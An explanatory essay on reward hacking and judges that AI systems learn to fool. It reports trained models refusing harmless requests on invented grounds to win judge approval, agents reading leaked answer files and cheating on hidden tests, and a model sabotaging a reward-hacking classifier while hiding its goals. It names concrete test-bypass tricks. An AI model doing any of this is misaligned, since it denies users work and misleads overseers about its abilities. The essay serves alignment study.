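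When the judges did not reason, most of the trained models again followed the familiar pattern. They eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell steeply. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither the largest judge nor a penalty for moving away from the original model prevented the fall.

Reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters gave a very different curve. Gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps, then quickly, and were still high at the end. A reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters only made the fall in gold scores less severe. On a graph, the larger judges' results look like a solution to reward hacking.

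Liu and colleagues then read 100 answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found the same strategy throughout. The model refused harmless requests on invented grounds and added text that presented the refusal as correct. The gold judge gave these answers high scores, although its instructions warned against manipulative answers. The researchers had included the warnings because they had seen such answers in earlier trials. They strengthened the warnings several times, but the judge still failed to detect the strategy.

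The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in the training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The trained Llama model won 89.6 per cent of the creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, ranking above the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, but it scored only 39.1 per cent on the benchmark's harder prompts. A second Llama model, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, also learned to write answers that misled the judge. It scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the harder prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both.

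The experiment used no independent human raters, and models trained from other starting points did worse on the benchmark. Even without human raters, it is clear that refusing to write an essay is a poor response to a request for one. If the experiment had recorded only the gold score, as Gao and colleagues did, these models would have looked successful. Gao and colleagues had expected manipulation to come from more powerful systems, but here a model with 8 billion parameters misled a judge roughly fifteen times its size. The model did not have to understand its judge to do this, and neither did the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

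### Agreement on ordinary answers

Developers usually choose a judge by how often it agrees with a trusted reference on a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues measured this for all their judges, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The results for several of them show how little the figure predicted about training:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold scores of the models trained against it |
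|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with marking criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning, but never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Failed to reach a high level |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | High at the end |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | High at the end |

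The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to reward hacking. Two other judges differed in agreement by only a tenth of a point, but gold scores stayed high only for models trained against one of them. The invented refusals showed that even high gold scores did not mean the answers were good.

The researchers measured agreement on 738 ordinary examples from the same collection as the judges' training data, but the language models then learned to write answers unlike anything in that collection. Relying on the measured agreement for those answers is the same mistake as relying on an inspector's excellent record with human engineers when the designs come from a search process.

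A judge's agreement with the gold judge still matters. When Liu and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter judge reason at greater length, its agreement rose from 79.9 to 89.3, and the models trained against it generally earned higher gold scores. They also found that training the judge on the gold judge's own reasoning was essential for those scores, though they did not establish why. One plausible explanation is that this training teaches the judge to make the same errors as the gold judge, so outputs that exploit those errors score well with both.

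An overall agreement figure can also conceal how often a judge passes bad work. This error matters most because an optimiser can exploit it, whereas it gains nothing when the judge fails good work. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, had the same small model assess customer-service agents using two sets of marking instructions. The difference in overall agreement was not statistically significant, but the judge passed 17.3 per cent of the failed attempts with one set and 11.5 per cent with the other. That difference amounts to only three attempts, and nobody optimised against either version, so the study illustrates the point more than it proves it.

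### A legal model that stopped answering

Simpler scorers measure less, and may not check the answer at all. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward formula that counted citations, legal jargon and words. The formula did not measure whether the model's answer was right, or whether it gave one. They tested the model on 320 further questions.

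| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |

Almost all of the loss in accuracy came from missing answers. When the model did answer, it was correct more often than before training, but this result rests on about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 54.2 to 20.0 per cent. The model had also been little better than chance before training, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training damaged its legal reasoning.

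Sahoo and Shenk describe this as strategic abstention. They prove that if a model can collect just as many points for citations, jargon and length without answering, then never answering is an optimal policy. But each response in their experiment was limited to 256 tokens and had to end with the answer, while the reward kept adding points for length beyond that limit. In the second half of training, the average response was 250 tokens long. The model may have learned to avoid committing itself, or it may have run out of room before it reached the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell which, and that a test with a higher limit could settle it.

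Under either interpretation, the training exploited the scoring formula. Similarly, a town that pays bridge designers by the page could get a long report that contains no bridge design.

### Prompt optimisation in production

Optimisation pressure can act on a system without changing the model inside it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes automatic loops that an engineer ran for several months for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. In each loop, one language model rewrites the instructions given to another, a scorer tests the result, and the software keeps the version that scores best.

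In one compliance task, an LLM judge assessed whether the system's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The optimiser found that the judge favoured certain terms and rewrote the instructions so that every explanation contained them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

Another optimisation loop was meant to bring the judge's ratings of software closer to reference ratings on a five-point scale. The optimiser replaced the judge's marking criteria with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the scoring program could not read, and the program recorded a 3 for everything without warning. Since most of the reference ratings were near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the broken version as the best. The fault occurred between the judge's output and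 the recorded score, and it did not require any tampering.

In early tests, some agents could also read files left over from previous evaluations, including the expected answers. They scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract questions. Without the files, the same system scored 68.1 per cent. Wahi noticed because the agents gave the expected answer to a faulty question, which required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest analysis would have produced that answer.

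A wrong label did more lasting damage. It marked a contract without the required tax clauses as compliant, so the system lost points for correctly reporting the omission. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the system's instructions. The label would have caused only one wrong result if it had been used once, but using it in the optimisation loop made the system worse at its task.

These reports come from one engineer using small test sets and mostly single runs, so the percentages are not estimates of how often such things happen elsewhere. They do show that the problem occurs in working systems, without a laboratory set-up designed to produce it. Wahi's experience also supports the doubts about agreement figures. Even before anyone had used it as a target, one judge tuned on 15 software projects matched the reference ratings exactly 80 per cent of the time on those projects, but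 only 51.9 per cent of the time on the full set of 54.

### Agents that work on the scorer

Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking into four levels by what the model exploits: surface features of the output, shortcuts that pass for reasoning, weaknesses of the evaluator, and the environment where the evaluation runs. The legal model exploited surface features, and Liu and colleagues' models exploited the evaluator. An agent that can run programs and open files can also reach the environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the scorer in their evaluation worked, rather than to steal the answers.

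Such behaviour makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is the time a person would need for the task, not the time the model spends on it. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In some tasks the model used its submissions to find out about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

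The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

The lowest figure is about the same as that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest amounts to nearly seven weeks of full-time work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. All three figures come from the same set of attempts.

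METR did not regard any of them as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success partly measures how well the model can defeat the tests. Leaving cheating out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. The standard method can err in both directions, because it gives no credit for tasks the model might have completed honestly but full credit for any cheating METR failed to notice.

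METR relied instead on other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that the model's abilities were probably not far beyond those of other leading systems. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

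The model's open cheating somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous behaviour. If a future model appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. The standard method would count each successful cheat that went unnoticed as a completed task, so the model's time horizon could rise without any improvement in its abilities.

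## Wanting the verdict or wanting the thing

Suppose the town tries two AI systems, and both usually submit sound designs that the inspector approves. One aims to design a bridge that stands and treats approval as evidence of success, while the other aims for the approval. As long as the inspector judges every design correctly, nobody could tell them apart by their work.

Then both systems discover that the inspector never reads past page 300 of the calculations. An ordinary design has a 90 per cent chance of approval and a 90 per cent chance of standing. A design whose weaknesses appear only after page 300 has a 99 per cent chance of approval and a 20 per cent chance of standing. The system that aims at approval submits the weak design, and the system that aims at a sound bridge submits the ordinary one.

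| Situation | System that aims at a sound bridge | System that aims at approval |
|---|---|---|
| It learns that the inspector skips the later pages | It checks those pages itself | It puts the weaknesses there |
| It could request a second, stricter inspector | It has a reason to ask | It has a reason not to ask |
| It thinks of a design that would confuse the inspector | It drops the design | It submits the design |

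### The argument against grader-optimisers

A *grader-optimiser* is an agent that aims at a high evaluation and not at the thing evaluated. The term comes from the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, who argues in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022) that nobody should try to build one. He starts from a design, used in several proposals for safe AI, in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. For example, developers who want an enormous number of diamonds would build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, then train the actor to find plans the grader rates highly.

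Turner thinks this fails even if the actor turns out exactly as the developers intended. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. The actor's main or only aim is a high evaluation. It cares about diamonds only because plans that make diamonds sometimes get high evaluations.
2. The actor can choose from a vast number of plans, including many that nobody has thought of.
3. The grader overrates some of those plans enormously.
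4. A capable actor looks for the plan with the highest evaluation, so it looks for the grader's errors.
5. As the actor becomes more capable, it finds worse errors, and its plans stop producing diamonds.

The third step is the most open to doubt. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. The experiment by Liu and colleagues gives his view some support, since a small language model learned to mislead a much larger judge.

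A correspondent objected that the argument seemed too broad. If the grader gives 1 point for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 for everything else, the highest-scoring plan is the intended one. Turner agreed, and limited his claim to plans that people could not have specified themselves. The limit makes little difference to the town, which would not need an AI if it could specify the drawings.

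One commenter called this the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. Turner thinks the label may be accurate but leaves out the important part. He compares two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink diamonds and the other white. He expects both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. An AI that aimed at high evaluations of its diamond-making would not, because an evaluation is a different kind of thing from a diamond. He doesn't think calling the AI's aim a less accurate proxy explains this difference.

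He also objects to building a system whose parts work against each other. The actor tries to fool the grader and the grader has to resist, so the developers spend effort defending against a search they set up themselves. He quotes a comparison with a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

### The two children

Turner illustrates the difference with a mother whose child has been wasting time at school. She can make the child care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the results value-child and evaluation-child.

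At first, both children do their homework. Evaluation-child chooses his plans by imagining how his mother would rate them. As he gets cleverer, he notices that plans that take him near the gym teacher rate a little higher, because his mother has a crush on the teacher. He works slightly less and spends more time near the gym. Much later, he discovers that if he draws certain marks on a blackboard and tilts his head by 63 degrees, his model of his mother returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to draw the marks, because drawing them isn't hard work.

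Value-child still makes plans and compares them. On the child's first day in Turner's account, his friends are talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game in maths class, so he asks a classmate about a homework problem and walks away. He is trying to pay attention in class, and he never asks how highly he would later rate the day.

In another of Turner's examples, a man called Bill finds his windows shattered and his diamonds gone. He quickly considers whether to call the police or think of other options first. He wants the diamonds back, so he isn't a grader-optimiser. In a second version, Bill is a grader-optimiser. He only wants to believe that he has diamonds, so he studies neuroscience to find better ways of deluding himself.

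The mother's choice is unrealistic, as Turner says, because no parent can instill either motive at will. The thought experiment compares the two motives after she has succeeded, so it cannot show which is easier to produce.

### Judges that the agent cannot reach

Evaluation-child searches for inputs that fool his model of his mother, so he never has to influence his real mother. The search works the same way if the judge is out of reach or doesn't exist. Turner gives the example of an agent that asks how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan if he thought about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so the agent can't influence him, but it can still look for a plan he would have mistakenly rated highly.

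Several remedies that stop an AI from influencing its judge therefore do not help here. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues proposed scoring future plans by the present reward function, so that an agent gains nothing by changing it. Turner replies that evaluation-child already does this, because he scores every plan with his present model of his mother. Similarly, an AI that aims for the mark the inspector would have given if the two had never been in contact has no reason to lobby him, but it still has a reason to find a design that would have fooled him.

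Making the imagined judge wiser may not be enough either. Suppose the grade is whatever a group of greatly improved humans would conclude after studying the plan for 5,000 years. Turner expects that at least one of the astronomically many possible plans would impair their thinking and make them give it a huge score. His argument would rule out many proposals for AI systems that aim at an overseer's approval or an idealised judge's verdict. He makes an exception for an agent with very few possible actions, because it would have little chance of finding an input that fools the grader.

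A commenter complained that Turner had confused a grader in the world, which an agent can manipulate by acting, with a grader in the agent's head. The commenter accepted that an agent could fool the internal grader, but saw no connection between doing so and taking dangerous actions. Turner answered that none of his arguments depends on a physical grader, and that open-ended tasks give the agent many more possible inputs to try. For instance, manipulating someone's emotions would be harder with a position in a computer game than with a real situation arranged to play on their insecurities.

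That answer explains why fooling a modelled judge may be easy, but not why it must be dangerous. The marks on the blackboard would harm nobody, whereas a design that fools a modelled inspector is dangerous because the town would build it.

### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that every planner searches for plans that score well. In a comment on an earlier essay by Turner, Wei Dai asked whether an agent that ignores most plans isn't still choosing the highest-scoring of the rest. Turner replied that he seldom considers more than three plans, and that most of the work goes into deciding what to think about next. He expects an agent that can reflect on its own thinking to avoid lines of thought that are likely to mislead it.

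Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, was not reassured by the small number of plans. In a comment on Turner's essay, he pointed out that a capable agent's two or three plans have already been selected from a much larger range, and that this selection could favour errors too.

Turner sketched a short program that starts with an empty plan, generates five changes to it, adopts the first one that increases the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. A commenter asked why this was not a grader-optimiser, since it keeps whatever its diamond evaluator rates more highly. The commenter also identified a plan that the two would treat differently, which was to study the evaluator and find a way to make it return a high number. A grader-optimiser would adopt that plan, but Turner's program would reject it because the evaluator would predict that it makes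 no diamonds.

This difference in behaviour is real, but it doesn't make the program safe. An agent that wants diamonds has no reason to look for its own errors, but it is still subject to the optimiser's curse.

Wei Dai also argued that an AI that does not search for the best-scoring plan would lose in fair competition with one that does. Turner thinks this is backwards, because an agent that considered every possible plan would waste effort defending its judgement against the most misleading ones. His reply works against an agent that considers every plan, but it is weaker against a competitor that searches only somewhat more widely, which is all a competitor would need to do.

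Shah's main objection is that an agent with slightly wrong values also fails. The mother's child might come to value difficult work, take harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse grades. A developer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward an AI for plans that produced them. Or the AI might learn to value any pretty, transparent rock and fill the universe with quartz. In the town's case, an AI rewarded for sound bridges might come to value weight if those bridges all happened to be heavy.

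Turner answers that values do not have to be perfect. In his view, a value is an influence on decisions that certain situations activate, and a person can lose part of that influence and still care. For example, someone who stops salivating at the word "candy" can still like candy. But a single plan that the grader badly overrates is enough to ruin a grader-optimiser, because the agent is looking for that plan.

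Shah accepted that a value can survive the loss of a part. His concern was that training might give the agent a different value, which it would then pursue with all its ability. He also thought Turner was holding graders to too high a standard, because a grader can have errors as long as the agent cannot exploit them.

Another participant suggested that a grader-optimiser must be worse because the grader has to resist deception as well as have the right standards. Shah replied that this depends on how large each difficulty is. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt to instil the right values directly fails 40 per cent of the time. Building a grader with the right standards fails 10 per cent of the time, and the agent fools an otherwise good grader 20 per cent of the time. The grader approach then fails 28 per cent of the time, which is less than 40 per cent despite the extra way to fail.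 Turner's argument implies that the chance of being fooled approaches 100 per cent as the agent becomes more capable. If he is right, the grader approach eventually does worse, but his argument gives little reason to expect this for systems of modest ability.

Human behavior is a third reason for doubt. Most people care about real things and not about their own evaluations, but Wei Dai pointed out that they still fall for scams and join cults, and that they invent crazy ideologies while honestly trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search through as many ideas as a society does, and so find as many dangerous ones. Turner replied that an adversary is usually trying to manipulate such people, but he conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had thought.

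The forum user tailcalled added a case with no adversary. Value-child reads some popular neuroscience, decides that brain surgery would make him more hard-working, and asks a friend to operate. Turner agreed that value-child could make such a mistake. He claims only that value-child would not seek out mistakes, whereas evaluation-child would. That is easier to defend than the broader claim that the right motive solves the problem.

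A judge might also refuse to rate what it cannot assess. Wei Dai said that if he had 5,000 years to evaluate a plan, he would spend the first 4,999 carefully improving himself and his AI helpers. If he still wasn't sure he could evaluate the plan safely, he would return an error without looking at it. Turner answered that the agent would still exploit his procedure unless the whole of it, from plan to grade, was perfectly robust.

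Refusal can help more than that answer suggests. The inspector could refuse every design longer than 50 pages without studying it, so a long design couldn't mislead him into thinking he can assess it. The AI would then have far fewer designs to choose from, and Turner accepts that the problem shrinks when an agent has few options. However, the inspector would turn away some excellent long designs and could still misjudge a short one. The rule also works only if a refusal counts as a failure in the AI's score.

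Finally, Wei Dai asked how the mother is supposed to make her child care about hard work. Turner said he did not know how to do it perfectly, but that it must be possible, because some people do care about hard work. He suggested giving the child sweets and praise for working hard, explaining what they are for, and telling stories with hard-working heroes. For diamonds, he has proposed starting with a pretrained model and rewarding it whenever it collects one.

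Somebody still has to recognise the diamonds, so the proposal depends on a judge's verdicts during training. Turner's argument doesn't rule this out, because he says it concerns what a trained agent is trying to do, not whether developers graded the agent in training. His proposal could work if training on verdicts tends to produce agents that want the thing being judged. But if it tends to produce agents that want the verdict, rewarding an AI for diamonds would create the grader-optimiser he wants to avoid.

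### Which agent training on verdicts produces

Turner argues that rewards shape a system during training, but the system need not aim at getting them. A system rewarded for bridge designs that a judge approved could come to aim at sound bridges or at approval. It could also acquire only habits, such as drawing thick decks, with no general aim behind them. For the same reason, Turner thinks a trained system is fairly unlikely to tamper with its reward.

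The opposing argument starts from the judge's mistakes. Suppose training consists of 1,000 design tasks. On 980 of them, the inspector approves only sound designs. On the other 20, he mistakenly approves only an unsound one.

| What the system aims at | Approvals on the 980 tasks | Approvals on the 20 tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound bridges | 980 | 0 | 980 |
| Approval | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

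Training favours whichever behaviour earns more reward, and here the system that aims for approval earns more. The advantage is small, but it appears every time the inspector makes such a mistake, and nothing in the rewards offsets it. A weak system could not exploit it, because it would not know when the inspector was wrong. A capable system might know that it was in training and have a good idea of how its judge works. Aiming for approval would then be a simple rule that fits all 1,000 tasks.

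The table assumes that the system already tries unsound designs on the 20 tasks. If it never tries one, the training algorithm has nothing to reinforce. A system that already cares about sound bridges by the time it can model the inspector may never try an unsound design. It could also learn a narrow exception for those 20 tasks without changing its general aim. Both positions are therefore consistent with how training works. Which one is right for a particular system depends on how often its judge is wrong, when the system becomes able to notice those errors, and what it cared about before then.

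The experiments on human and model judges don't settle the question either. Wen and colleagues' models became better at defending wrong answers, but that could come from a desire for approval or from a habit of writing convincingly. To learn about motives, researchers have to see what a system does when the trained behaviour is no longer rewarded.

### Reward hacking in production training environments

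Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment of this kind in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in additional training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks they knew it was possible to cheat on.

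One trick made the program exit with a success code before any tests had run. Another returned an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeded. The model could also alter the software that reports test results so that failures appeared as passes. These tricks are like falsifying the town's inspection without improving the bridge.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. They also tested it for bad behaviour that the training had never rewarded, and found that this behaviour increased sharply when the model learned to cheat. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. In about half of its responses to simple questions, such as what its goals were, it reasoned about how to appear well-behaved. In one response, it wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to hack into Anthropic's servers,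 but told the user that it wanted to be helpful.

In another test, the model worked as a programming assistant on a safety research project. The researchers asked it to help write a classifier to detect reward hacking. In 12 per cent of runs, it deliberately sabotaged the work, and its classifiers were only 65 per cent as effective as those from a baseline model.

Ordinary RLHF with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations that resembled those prompts, but the model still misbehaved on agentic tasks. A developer who tested it only in conversation could have concluded that the problem was gone.

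The researchers then added a line to the prompt during reinforcement learning, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, for instance because it would help them understand their training environments. The model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of the tasks, but its misbehaviour on the other tests fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Anthropic calls this *inoculation prompting*, and said it had begun using a milder version to train Claude. The researchers argue that a pretrained model associates cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour, so training that reinforces cheating against instructions also reinforces the rest. They say this association is weaker when the prompt permits cheating.

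This supports Turner's view that reward alone does not determine a system's aims. The tests rewarded the same tricks equally under both prompts, yet the resulting models behaved very differently elsewhere. If training on an exploitable verdict simply produced a desire for that verdict, one extra line in the prompt should not have mattered so much.

Training on faulty verdicts still does not look safe. Without the added line, rewarding a model for passing tests led it to do harm in situations that involved no tests. The added line also did not stop the cheating. A town that used this remedy might get an AI that was honest in conversation but still submitted fraudulent bridge designs.

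It is much less clear whether any of these models was a grader-optimiser. Neither helping a malicious user nor planning to break into a company's servers earns a test score, so much of the behaviour looks more like general bad character than a desire for high marks. The sabotaged classifier is ambiguous, because a model that wanted to go on cheating would also have a reason to weaken the detector. The model's written reasoning is evidence about its aims, but may be inaccurate. The researchers also supplied the tricks and chose tasks where they would work, so the results show what can follow once a model learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary training leads there.

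If Wijk and colleagues are right that OpenAI's agents mainly wanted to understand their scorer when they attacked Hugging Face, the attack looks more like an interest in the verdict itself. A grader-optimiser would want to understand its scorer, but an agent that only wanted to complete its assigned task would also have a reason to find out what counted as completing it. The attack alone is not enough to tell which kind of agent these were.

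## Rewording the instruction

Suppose the town's AI does pursue whatever goal its instruction states. The engineer told it to win the inspector's approval, so she could try stating a goal closer to building a bridge that stands. Each of the four wordings below matches an idea AI safety researchers have studied.

### "The inspector approves, and you do not influence him"

The simplest fix is to forbid the AI to bribe the inspector, flatter him or forge his approval. Even if the AI obeys, it can still choose designs that he overrates without being manipulated, such as the trick designs.

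An AI that took a ban on influencing the inspector literally could not submit anything, because he has to read something before he can approve a design, and whatever the AI writes will affect him. If the engineer told the AI to influence him as little as possible, it might send drawings with no explanation. She could forbid only manipulation, but that is hard to separate from honest persuasion, so she may find it easier to list forbidden methods.

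Yudkowsky calls the usual result of such lists the *nearest unblocked strategy*. In the notation of Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an AI's criterion ranks X highest, and its designers add a penalty P that they think excludes X and everything like it. The next-best option may then be X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger P. In an invented example, the AI knows that there is silt under the west bank:

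| What the AI does about the silt | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Leaves the west-bank boreholes out of the file | 97% |
| Puts them in an appendix on page 400 | 96% |
| Reports only the average for both banks | 94% |
| Redesigns the foundations and explains why | 80% |

If the engineer doesn't forbid the AI to omit data, it leaves the boreholes out. If she does, it moves them to page 400, and its score drops by one percentage point. It redesigns the foundations only when she has blocked every method that scores above 80 per cent, including any she hasn't thought of. Williams and colleagues saw a similar shift in a chatbot that lied about bookings. When they filtered out the lies, it began to talk users out of travelling.

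*Nearest unblocked strategy* names three conditions under which to expect this. The AI must be searching for options that serve its goal, there must be too many similar options for anyone to list, and the AI must lack an exact definition of what people value. Noughts and crosses does not meet the second condition. If designers forbid a program to play in the centre, they can check every other square and confirm that none serves the same purpose. Chess does not meet the third, because the program has an exact definition of winning that nobody has to keep patching. But if a weak early program kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board, it might switch to the left edge when its programmers forbade the right. People do much the same when a law bans a profitable practice and they adopt another that is barely legal.

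A ban can sound simple because one word covers a complicated set of things. "Poisonous" is one word, but the molecules it covers have no simple chemical description. "Misleading" is similar. A person who has seen three misleading ground reports can usually recognise a fourth, but an AI cannot determine from three examples which reports count as misleading.

Yudkowsky's idea of *edge instantiation* explains why the AI's first choice may already be strange. The option that scores highest on a stated goal often lies at an extreme of what is possible, where people would not have thought to look. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives the example of an AI told to paint all cars pink, which might paint everything pink to be sure of including anything that could count as a car. For the town, the design most certain to pass might be a solid concrete bank across the valley.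 No inspector could doubt its strength, but it would block the river. If the engineer banned solid banks, the AI might propose one with a single small pipe in it.

She could instead list what the AI may do. *Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends this, and Arbital describes a related way to learn a category from examples, which is to choose the narrowest simple rule that fits them. If 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not, "all odd numbers" fits, but "odd numbers from 3 to 19" also fits and includes far fewer numbers. The town could likewise allow the AI to send only a complete borehole log, calculations in a standard layout and a two-page summary. The AI would then have far fewer ways to mislead the inspector, though it could still word the summary misleadingly. But a standard form has no space for anything new, including an honest account of the new steel.

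### "The inspector would approve if he were fully informed"

The engineer could instead tell the AI to win the approval of an imagined inspector who knows all the relevant facts. The AI would then gain nothing by hiding the boreholes or lobbying the real inspector, but it could still explain the new steel to him.

Someone now has to define the imagined inspector, including whether he has an afternoon or ten years to study the design. Over ten years, the order in which he learns things could affect his conclusions, and he might come to want different things from a bridge. If the AI settles these details, it can choose the version of him that is easiest to please. Turner's objection to idealised judges also applies, because the AI could search for a design that even this inspector would wrongly approve.

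Nobody can consult the fully informed inspector, either, so he is no use as a test unless the town can actually inform the real one. A comment under Arbital's list of open problems describes an AI that makes burritos. Its designers might define a burrito as anything that would pass a certain test, given enough time, and choose a test that people can actually run. Or they might give the AI examples and hope that it extends the concept to new cases as they intended. The commenter was optimistic about using a test but felt hopeless about relying on examples.

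To do that, the town has to find out what the AI knows. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described this problem in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone even though the camera image looks normal. The researchers would like to use cases where people know the right answers to train a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions using what the AI has worked out.

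At least two kinds of reporter would pass that training. A *direct translator* states what the AI has worked out about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the camera image. The two give the same answers whenever the person would be right.

In the bridge example, suppose the town trains a reporter on 1,000 old sites where engineers drilled both banks thoroughly. Each time, the reporter is asked whether there is silt under the west pier, and both kinds of reporter always answer correctly. At the new site, the file covers only the east bank, but the AI has inferred from the river's old course that the west bank is silt. The direct translator answers yes and the human simulator answers no. Training on another 1,000 thoroughly drilled sites would not distinguish the two reporters. If the engineers had got a few of the training answers wrong, the human simulator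 would fit those answers better, because it would reproduce the mistakes. No known training method is guaranteed to produce the direct translator.

Arbital describes the same ambiguity in an AI's goal. In its example, a person presses a button whenever someone holds a strawberry up to the AI's camera. "Strawberries" and "whatever makes this person press the button" fit the training equally well, but an AI that learned the second goal might study the person to find other ways of getting the button pressed. One suggestion is to require the AI's goal to relate the object directly to the button, without going through the person, but nobody has shown how to do this in a large trained system.

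A comment on the same page gives a second-hand account of a real case from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team showed a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognise success, then trained it to produce what it recognised. The robot placed the block so that it looked slotted to the cameras but was far away. The team apparently solved this by giving the robot the positions of its own joints, which worked because they knew which information was missing. The engineer could likewise ask for boreholes on the west bank if she knew that it mattered, but Eliciting latent knowledge is about the flaws that she would not know to ask about.

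### "Take only steps that the inspector approves in advance"

The instruction could also require the AI to propose each step to the real inspector before taking it. He could then refuse a drilling plan that skips the west bank, or a memo that looks like lobbying.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed something similar in 2014 under the name *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest after thinking about it at length, rather than choosing actions by their expected results. The agent can predict this rating, so it doesn't have to ask each time.

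If a user asks this kind of agent to make all cars pink, the agent treats the request as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve, according to a comment under Arbital's page. A user would reject a step with huge side effects, so the agent could learn to avoid side effects without anyone defining them. The commenter thinks most such problems can become ordinary learning problems. Someone replying in the same discussion worries that the test may come too late. A simple system might seem to have learned the concept perfectly only because its test problems were just like its training problems.

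*MONA*, the training method that ignores later rewards, is a version of this idea. The name is short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected total of later rewards

MONA instead maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

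One experiment used invented loan applications and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. Gemini first summarised an application, and a second model penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. Gemini then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only its own summary, gaining 1 point if its decision matched the correct label and losing 1 if it didn't. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the label, while checking whether income exceeded expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

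| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the label | Nearly all | About 70% |
| Penalties for mentioning nationality | Almost none | Almost none |
| Effect of changing only the nationality | Much lower score | Practically none |

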